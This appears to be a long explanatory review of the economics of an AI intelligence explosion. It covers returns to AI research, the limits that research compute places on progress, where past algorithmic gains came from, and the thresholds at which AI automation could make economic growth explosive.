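Suppose every round of improvement takes three months. Even if each round brings a far larger gain than the last, a year has only four rounds, and four finite gains add up to a finite gain. Software can then grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a certain date, as it does in the equation when r is above 1. For that, the rounds must shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers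 might run on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and technology remains finite at every date.

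Few people expect software to become infinitely good, so the practical question is how soon the doublings stop getting faster. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks, but the longest training runs currently last three months or more. To keep up that pace, laboratories would have to get several doublings from each run, shorten the runs, or find most of their gains without training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an existing model as one way around the delay, but they have no direct evidence on how far this can go. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research comes partly from the same delays.

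Ord thinks progress would probably pass through several phases. It would accelerate while AI replaced slow human steps and shortened each round of improvement. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth might settle at a high but steady percentage, then level off as software approached some limit. Steady growth could still be fast. If the shortest possible round took a month and doubled the quality of software, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year.

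Under his analysis, an explosion is also harder to recognise. If monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and kept rising by ten points a month, technology would stay finite at every date, even though the growth would look like the approach to a singularity. He suggests that laboratories should have to report their generation times.

### Where software progress could stop

However high r is today, it must eventually fall below 1, because a fixed set of computers can do only so much. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. In the calculation with λ at 1.40, software must become about 360 times as good before growth is ten times as fast. If software could improve only 100-fold on the same hardware, growth would peak at about six times today's rate. Past gains give some reason to think software has room to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the time needed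 to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. However, researchers used ever larger computers to achieve those gains, and the easiest ones are gone.

Progress could also stall long before reaching a physical limit. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the hardware, and that AI may lack data on skills people cannot easily put into words. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Where no such check exists, even unlimited efficiency might not produce a capable system.

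If AI could improve only some parts of AI development, progress would speed up for a while and then slow, rather than keep accelerating. By Amdahl's law, if AI could improve only one of two training processes that each use half the computing power, training would always need at least half as much computing power as before. Some routines already run close to the hardware's maximum speed. A routine that reaches 50 percent of the maximum can at most double in speed, while other methods have improved by factors of hundreds. AI will probably help first with problems that allow quick tests, such as reducing the computing power needed to run a model, and later with designing new kinds of model.

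### How strong is the feedback now?

Most of these estimates concern a laboratory that AI runs by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first published in July 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI's own contribution is enough to keep progress speeding up without any more researchers or computers. They divide the feedback into three parts and multiply them:

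- the return to research, which is r
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable
- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1 percent more efficient

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The paper sets r to 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On past evidence, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points.

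Cunningham and his co-authors have no good estimate of the remaining part, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. With r at 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15 percent for each point on the index. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The product of the three parts is then roughly 0.6, and they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

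Even with a product of 0.6, an initial gain of one unit leads to a further gain of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If the feedback stayed at that strength, software would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as it would if AI contributed nothing to research.

The conclusion also depends on uncertain estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting improvements of every kind. That figure doubles r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the present 9 percent already exceeds. Another of its estimates, a 2.5-fold gain each year for the main stage of training in the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18 percent. The 9 percent figure is just as uncertain, because programmers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

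The number of AI researchers has probably also risen sharply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is growing faster than the threefold rate in the calculation, and software progress has not sped up to match, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

Cunningham and Whitfill of METR described the calculation in a July 2026 note as very loose and meant as a first draft. They consider several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

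An acceleration could also be real but confined to AI research. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, which is all the feedback loop requires, while improving much more slowly at other work. The laboratories' own measures of efficiency would then rise rapidly, with little effect on most of the economy.

### What the laboratories could publish

Much of this uncertainty persists because AI companies don't publish the relevant records. Cunningham and his co-authors list figures that they think companies could release. To calculate r, outsiders need to know how much computing power went into training each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also need to know how a laboratory's research budget is split between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and his co-authors found no public data on the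 last item.

A laboratory could measure how much research effort rises with capability by giving randomly chosen researchers a more capable model and comparing their progress with that of the others. This would show the effect of a better model, whereas most existing studies compare AI with no AI. Companies could also report what share of their technical advances came from AI. Anthropic has begun to publish something similar. It sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. But as Tadepalli notes, it released only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks still depend on people.

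## Does AI research need more computing power to go faster?

Most of the estimates of r count researchers and leave out the computers they use. But AI researchers test their ideas by experiment, and nobody knows whether a new training method works until someone has trained a model with it. If AI did all the thinking on fixed hardware, millions of AI researchers might end up waiting for research compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses for experiments. (This shortage differs from the serial depth of experiments, which more machines would not relieve.)

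For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each employee. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times as much thinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out this bottleneck. Its model includes only the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers, so its result that 49 percent of draws lead to an intelligence explosion assumes that computing power for experiments never runs short.

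### How fixed hardware limits research

To include experiments, economists replace e·S in the idea production function with a combination of two inputs:

research input = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, and L is human and AI research labour combined. K and L both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. It corresponds to θ in Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, so σ = 1/(1−ρ).

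If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and research input approaches (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, this limit is 2^5, or 32. The table also shows how much research input rises for smaller increases in labour.

| Research labour (today = 1) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
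| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 900 | 30 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 4 | 2 |

These are also the initial speed-ups if λ is 1. If λ is one half, the limit of 32 falls to about 5.7.

The limit also depends on the assumption of equal weights. The weight on compute is the percentage by which research input rises today when compute alone rises by 1 percent. If this weight is two thirds instead of one half, the limit for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

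Even a limited speed-up in research can greatly improve a laboratory's software. Suppose a laboratory gains unlimited AI researchers overnight, ρ is −0.2, λ is 1 and β is 0.72, one of the values that fitted the data on AI software. If its software had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would at first improve 32 times as fast, then slow down as ideas got harder to find. After about nine months, progress would be back to its old pace and the software would be roughly 120 times as good. If ρ were −0.5, the software would be only about seven times as good when progress returned to its old pace.

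Researchers at Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that an explosion would soon end. They took their σ from a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated it at 0.7 for labour and capital. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit of about six. It is unclear whether an estimate for factories applies to AI laboratories.

### What AI laboratories have spent

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They first worked out how σ affects whether an explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion requires r above 1, as usual. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware limits research input, so the rising difficulty of finding ideas eventually stops progress from accelerating. An explosion would then require β below zero, meaning that ideas get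 easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. That share should have fallen if compute were a poor replacement for researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages leads a laboratory to use six times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute triples relative to its spending on wages.

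They then changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. The largest AI models have grown enormously, so researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that was informative about a 2016 one. The second version therefore counts only experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, yet the laboratories' spending on compute still rose relative to their spending on wages. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

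The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The data cannot settle this, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu had one news report, which put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, since the estimates depend on changes over time. But assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they accept that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself is doubtful, since an Epoch AI analysis cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

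The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that a fixed supply of compute would eventually limit how much extra labour can speed up research. In practice, that limit would matter only late in an intelligence explosion, because with equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 still lets unlimited labour speed up research more than 300-fold.

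Whitfill and Wu see one reason to prefer the second version. If the first were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. This is evidence against the high estimate, though it is far from decisive because there are so few observations and the data involve so much guesswork.

### Returns to research after counting compute

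Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of r for AI software were mostly above 1, also calculated how those estimates change if experiments need compute. They assumed the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, so research input is K^w × L^(1−w), where w is the weight on compute. On fixed hardware only L grows, so r must be multiplied by 1 − w.

In a competitive market, w equals compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts the share at 59 percent. The share rises to about 75 percent if we count only research staff and include their equity and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds, which cuts their estimates of r to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision.

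They also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022 instead of from counts of published papers. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while software became about three times as efficient. With a weight of two thirds on compute, r is about 0.96 before the adjustment and 0.32 after it. Software would have had to improve about 32-fold a year for the adjusted figure to reach 1.

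Compute's large share of spending also sets AI research apart from other research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives labour a weight of 0.7 in its model of technology as a whole, to match labour's share of American R&D spending. In AI research, the split is roughly reversed, with compute taking the larger share. Adding researchers therefore contributes less to AI research than to most other kinds, unless they can get more out of experiments.

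### Old ideas on bigger computers

Compute may also have inflated the measured speed of software progress, the other half of the calculation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training a language model to a given standard took about 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012. It estimates that the transformer, introduced in 2017, provided only about a fifth of this gain (measured in logarithms, so that successive multiplications add up) and that many other improvements provided the rest.

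Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older equivalents and measured how much more computing power it needed to predict text as accurately. Most of the modern components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

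Gundlach and colleagues found the missing progress by training models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one that took more computing power, though neither design had changed. When they extended the trend to the largest training runs of 2023, the total gain came to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that help more as computing power grows, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

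If a laboratory uses only transformers and trains a larger model each year, comparing its models with LSTMs will show software progress every year, even if its researchers discover nothing. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

This makes past estimates of r too high to apply when hardware is fixed. Suppose an estimate puts r at 1.5, but half of the measured doublings in software efficiency came from running known methods on bigger computers. Research effort then produced only the other half, and r is 0.75. In models of an explosion, all the progress comes from researchers, or from researchers and their experiments. Epoch AI pointed out in a 2026 review that none of these models explicitly treats larger training runs as a source of software progress.

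Fixed hardware would remove only the part of the gain from a better design that depends on further growth in computing power, so the 88 percent does not mean that only 12 percent of progress would survive. If AI researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, they would get the whole gain at today's scale, using computers that already exist.

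The evidence also relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power to which the results are extended, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error over that range. Even with the extrapolation, a 6.5-fold gap remains between 3,360 and 22,000. Scale also doesn't explain the most recent progress well, since models improved a good deal in the year before the review although training compute grew little.

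Another correction raises r. The review estimates that software now becomes about ten times as efficient each year, counting the later stages of training, with a range of 2 to 50. Replacing the usual factor of three with ten in Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's inputs would raise the adjusted r from 0.32 to about 0.67. Its author now considers an explosion less likely than before, but doesn't think the bottleneck rules it out.

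### Better data

The other possible explanation for the missing progress is better data. Epoch AI observes that ten-fold progress every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. The training data changed much more. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now they select, clean and rewrite text, and generate much of it with other AI models. According to the review, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the best case for this explanation.

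Training a model on another model's output can save a great deal of computing power. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to be done first. With this method, a laboratory can match its own best model much more easily than it can surpass it.

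Researchers disagree about how much data contributed. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. They did not experiment with data themselves, and their test, predicting text, is poorly suited to comparing collections because the score depends on which text the model has to predict. The benefits of better data may be clearer in tests of mathematics or programming. Millidge also sees signs that methods have begun to matter more, including new designs at large laboratories and the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. That success still depended partly on earlier data, because a model has to solve some of the tasks by itself before practice can improve it.

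If most progress comes from data, an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can produce its own data. AI might be able to do this without larger training runs for tasks where a computer can check the answers. For other work, one objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this and other data problems and concludes that they would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

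### Getting more from each experiment

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who co-wrote the report on the software explosion, calls the shortage of compute the best objection to the idea. But in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he writes that the shortage would probably not slow an explosion until it was well advanced.

His most important point is that researchers need experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each experiment takes. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Since it can also run twice as many AI researchers, research input doubles whatever the value of ρ. The adjustment that cut r to a third would disappear, and the estimate for language models would return to 1.89.

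Davidson's reply works only if experiments can keep using models of the same ability. If those models have to improve along with the best ones, better software does not make more experiments possible. For example, if a useful experiment always takes 1 percent of the computing power of the largest training run, a hundred experiments use as much as the run itself, even when better software makes the largest model more capable. So the reply fails if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right.

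One of Davidson's two answers is that near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because software progress has not slowed over the past decade even though laboratories have been able to run fewer and fewer of them. But the findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this argument. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, its steady pace does not show that researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate.

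His other answer is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones, though some experience suggests otherwise. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably not have helped one as small as GPT-2. But the evidence that progress depends on scale also comes from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated to frontier models from how the results changed with size. Either that extrapolation is sound, and researchers can sometimes identify an idea that will work at scale without a frontier training run, or the evidence that progress depends on scale is weaker.

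More capable researchers could also waste fewer experiments by designing them better and stopping failures early. Economic estimates of ρ describe what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. With equal weights, the same hardware could not support that speed-up if ρ were −0.4 or lower. However, the survey is tiny, and the respondents were guessing about something nobody has observed.

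A commenter on his post made a similar argument by imagining a company with OpenAI's computers but staffed only by aliens who think a tenth as fast and are mostly less able. If that company would progress much more slowly than OpenAI, it would be odd if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the human level. Davidson thinks this is probably the best argument against the version with near-frontier experiments. A defender of that version could reply that the aliens would have more compute than they could use, whereas real AI researchers constantly ask for more.

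Estimates of ρ from ordinary industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but there are other reasons they may not apply. They usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also tend to measure what happens within a few years. Over longer periods, firms find ways to use whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

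The history of AI research also counts against a very negative ρ. The same commenter estimated that compute for experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If each were a poor replacement for the other, the scarcer input should by now limit progress so much that adding more of the other is nearly worthless, yet laboratories still pay heavily for both. Davidson found this persuasive, but noted that the argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

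Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that this range makes little difference in the early stages. The table partly contradicts the second claim, because with 900 times the labour, research input rises 30-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if it is −0.2. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. Epoch AI's review, which takes the bottleneck more seriously, gives about 15 percent for an improvement of that size.

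### Experiments that would help

Both sides are extrapolating from data that were not collected to answer this question. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. To measure σ, an experiment would also have to vary labour by a large factor. Doubling labour raises research input 1.33-fold if ρ is −1 and 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Multiplying labour by 900 raises research input 2-fold if ρ is −1 and 30-fold if ρ is 0. A laboratory could not hire 900 times as many people for a test, but it could run 900 times as many AI agents while keeping the budget for experiments fixed.

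METR's test on the NanoGPT training problem could be adapted to measure how far AI agents' thinking and experiments can replace each other. The original test gave each agent a single budget, while the new version would set separate budgets for thinking and experiments. Larger teams also duplicate work, so the test would have to compare different compute budgets at each team size to separate the effect of duplicated work from that of a compute shortage.

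Such a test on a small model would not show whether experiments must grow with the frontier. A laboratory could find out by taking many ideas that looked promising in small experiments and trying all of them at increasing sizes, including those it would normally drop. If the small results reliably predicted which ideas worked at the largest size, Davidson's replies would be much more convincing. If the rankings kept changing, AI researchers on fixed hardware would soon run short of useful experiments. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' component tests at larger scale, with old and new training data, would also show how much past progress came from methods, from data and from bigger computers. These tests need far more computing power than most outside researchers have, so AI companies are best placed to run them.

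## How much would faster research add to economic growth?

If AI overcame these limits and made research everywhere twice as fast, living standards would not grow twice as fast, because research is only one source of their growth and firms need time and new equipment to use what researchers find. AI can also do ordinary work in offices, shops and factories, which may matter more for growth than its contribution to research.

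### Research's share of growth

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) breaks down the growth of American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more machines and buildings. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 of those points to research that private firms paid for.

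Government pays for only about a quarter of American research, but the benefits of public research may spread more widely. Epoch relies on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which studied what followed large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. It concludes that government-funded research accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, which adds another 0.2 points. All formal research together then contributes 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Epoch attributes much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

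Fieldhouse and Mertens have since lowered their estimate from a quarter to a fifth, which barely changes the total. The treatment of capital matters more. Firms buy more machines partly because technology has improved, but in the accounting the extra output is counted as coming from the machines. In Solow's model, with capital's share at one third, a lasting 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by 1.5 percent, once firms have added the capital. Research then contributes 0.6 points instead of 0.4, or nearly a third of productivity growth. If research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, it would contribute 1.2 points, or nearly two thirds.

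The table shows how fast labour productivity would grow if research sped up and its other sources stayed the same.

| Pace of research | If research now contributes 0.4 points | If it contributes 0.8 points | If it contributes 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Twice as fast | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Three times as fast | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Ten times as fast | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.7% |

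These rates would not last, because ideas get harder to find. In the earlier example with β at 3, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress shrank to a threefold increase after ten years.

### High returns on a small outlay

Research benefits many people who did not pay for it, and growth accounting may miss some of those benefits. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Summers calculate the return for the whole economy at once instead of tracing each benefit separately. Their total includes gains such as those to imitators and later researchers, and subtracts losses to firms whose customers switch to a new product. They conclude that even under conservative assumptions the social benefits of innovation are many times its cost. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, gives their result as $5 for every dollar of R&D. Fieldhouse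 and Mertens find returns of 140 to 210 percent on non-defence government research, so a dollar added to the stock of such research would raise output by roughly $1.40 to $2.10 a year.

Research can have high returns without driving most growth, because countries spend so little on it. The United States spends about 3 percent of its output on R&D. If a year's research raises output permanently, and we discount future gains at 5 percent a year, the gain is worth 20 times its annual size. Epoch's 0.4 percent is therefore worth 8 percent of a year's output, or about $2.70 for each dollar spent. If research caused all 0.8 points of TFP growth, each dollar would return about $5.30. This is much cruder than Jones and Summers's calculation, but by this method a return of $5 would mean that Epoch had understated the contribution of research by a factor of about two.

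Epoch also compares its figures with what Americans invest, which is about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D. That five-to-one ratio matches Epoch's estimates of how much capital deepening and private research contribute to growth. This is a weak check because firms choose those amounts for their own profit, so the ratio could be the same even if research did a great deal for everyone else.

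Its better argument is that total factor productivity differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research, so research is unlikely to explain most of the variation. But productivity statistics leave out most of the value of longer and healthier lives, so faster medical research could be worth far more than it adds to measured growth.

### Would AI be worth more in ordinary jobs?

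Epoch accepts that AI that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but disputes that research would be the most valuable use of AI that capable. One percent more labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent, which Epoch thinks is around five times the effect of one percent more research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, labour would still have twice the effect of research. On these estimates, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52 percent, while doubling research would eventually raise it by 9 to 23 percent.

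However, doubling all labour takes far more AI workers than doubling research labour. By Epoch's figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If equipment and other costs make up a third of research budgets, a dollar spent on research eventually adds roughly three to seven times as much output as a dollar spent on ordinary wages. Most AI may well end up in ordinary jobs because there are so many of them. But as long as computing power is scarce, the economy would gain by moving some of it to research. Epoch points out that firms have little reason to do this because most of the benefit goes to others.

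Epoch also expects AI to take over much ordinary work before it takes over research. It judged that only six of the 14 tasks an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so it would already have changed the rest of the economy.

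This argument is convincing for laboratory science but much less so for AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers. Some of Epoch's judgements are also out of date. It judged that planning and directing studies takes more than abstract reasoning, but in one of Anthropic's experiments Claude agents have since designed every test themselves. AI can also speed up science without doing a scientist's whole job.

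### From discovery to use

A discovery adds nothing to output until somebody uses it. If AI designed a better battery tomorrow, a company would still have to test it, build a factory and persuade carmakers to redesign their cars. Jones and Summers allow for such delays in their calculation. In the rough calculation above, a ten-year delay would cut the return on a dollar of research from $5.30 to about $3.30.

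Firms take time to build capital even after they have adopted a technology. In Solow's model, if capital wears out at 5 percent a year and the economy grows at 3 percent, firms need about 13 years to add half of the capital that a better technology justifies. Part of the 1.2 points in the table's last column therefore arrives slowly.

AI could shorten these delays if it also worked in construction, factories and administration. Epoch expects that even after AI takes over research, AI will speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. So the benefit of AI in research depends partly on how much work AI can do outside research.

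### When advances in one field help another

Growth accounting treats research as a single activity, but progress in one field helps research in others. Better chips make AI cheaper to run, and better AI can help engineers design chips. Almeida and colleagues include such a link in one of their three models, which has two kinds of technology, AI algorithms and everything else. Progress in each makes researchers in the other more effective.

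In the first simulation, λ is 0.8, β is 3.1 for technology in general and 0.4 for AI algorithms, and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. Growth settles at 1.6 percent a year for general technology and 5.2 percent for AI algorithms. Without help from AI, general technology would grow by only about 0.26 percent a year under the same equation. AI therefore raises the long-run growth rate of general technology about sixfold, but doesn't make growth accelerate without limit.

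Almeida and colleagues get explosive growth only when they set β below zero for AI algorithms or for both kinds of technology, so that past ideas make new ones easier to find. In their other simulations, AI brings at most a temporary burst of growth, lasting around ten years in one case. After that, growth follows population again.

Their equations allow an explosion more easily than these simulations suggest. In this model, growth explodes whenever the product of the two values of β is less than λ squared. In the first simulation, the product is 1.24 and λ squared is 0.64. But Almeida and colleagues use chips as a stand-in for AI, and their β of 0.4 is Bloom and colleagues' estimate for TFP in the semiconductor industry. The estimate for the number of transistors on a chip is 0.2, which would lower the product to 0.62, just low enough for an explosion. On the other hand, the model assumes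 that doubling the quality of AI algorithms doubles research input in every other field, which greatly overstates AI's effect while people still do much of the work.

### Why 13 percent might be enough

Davidson and colleagues combine this kind of technological feedback with an economic one, in which extra output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the condition more simply. Every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. To check whether this holds, they need to know labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

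In one calculation, long-run growth doubles if AI does 8 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research, and becomes explosive at 13 percent. The effect rises steeply because each round of feedback adds to the next.

A simplified version shows why the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks, λ is 1 and labour's share of output is 0.6. The number of AI workers depends on how much the economy spends on computers, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how efficient the software is. The table shows how much a 1 percent increase in AI workers raises their number in the next round.

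| Channel | Further increase in AI workers |
|---|---|
| AI produces more goods and services, which pay for more computers | f percent |
| AI improves technology in general (β = 3.4), which also raises output | 0.5 × f percent |
| AI improves chips (β = 0.2) | 5 × f percent |
| AI improves its own software (β = 1) | f percent |
| Total | 7.5 × f percent |

If the total is above 1 percent, which happens when f is above 13 percent, every round is larger than the last. This threshold matches the published one exactly, but that is partly luck, because the full model is more detailed. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in production, compared with five times in the simpler calculation here.

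Chip research supplies two thirds of the total, so the threshold depends heavily on β for chips. If β is 0.4, the estimate based on the semiconductor industry's TFP, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and if it is 1, to 29 percent. The low estimate comes from four decades in which chips improved extraordinarily fast, and they may not continue to do so. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives hardware better odds than software. It gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

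The importance of chips also explains much of the disagreement with Epoch, which infers the value of research from its past contribution to growth. Doubling computing power has in the past given people better tools, but if AI can do people's work, it would in effect add workers. Research on chips could then contribute much more to growth than it ever has, so its past share of growth is not a good estimate of its future share.

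Just above the threshold, output might still take many decades to explode, according to Davidson and colleagues. Their six-year scenario assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and it leaves out bottlenecks. A new chip factory takes years to build, so six years would allow very few rounds of the hardware loop.

### Bottlenecks in research and again in production

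The 13 percent threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower, each 1 percent increase in AI workers adds less to the total amount of work as their number grows. Suppose the elasticity is one half, AI does 13 percent of tasks, and every task initially receives the same amount of work. At first, 1 percent more AI workers raises the total amount of work by 0.13 percent. Once there are ten times as many AI workers, another 1 percent raises it by only about 0.015 percent, so the feedback almost disappears. To restore the feedback to its original strength, AI would have to do about a third of all tasks.

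Davidson and colleagues call this weakening "endogenous dampening" and consider bottlenecks an important feature of AI's economics. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The threshold then depends on how fast the share of tasks done by AI rises, rather than on a fixed share.

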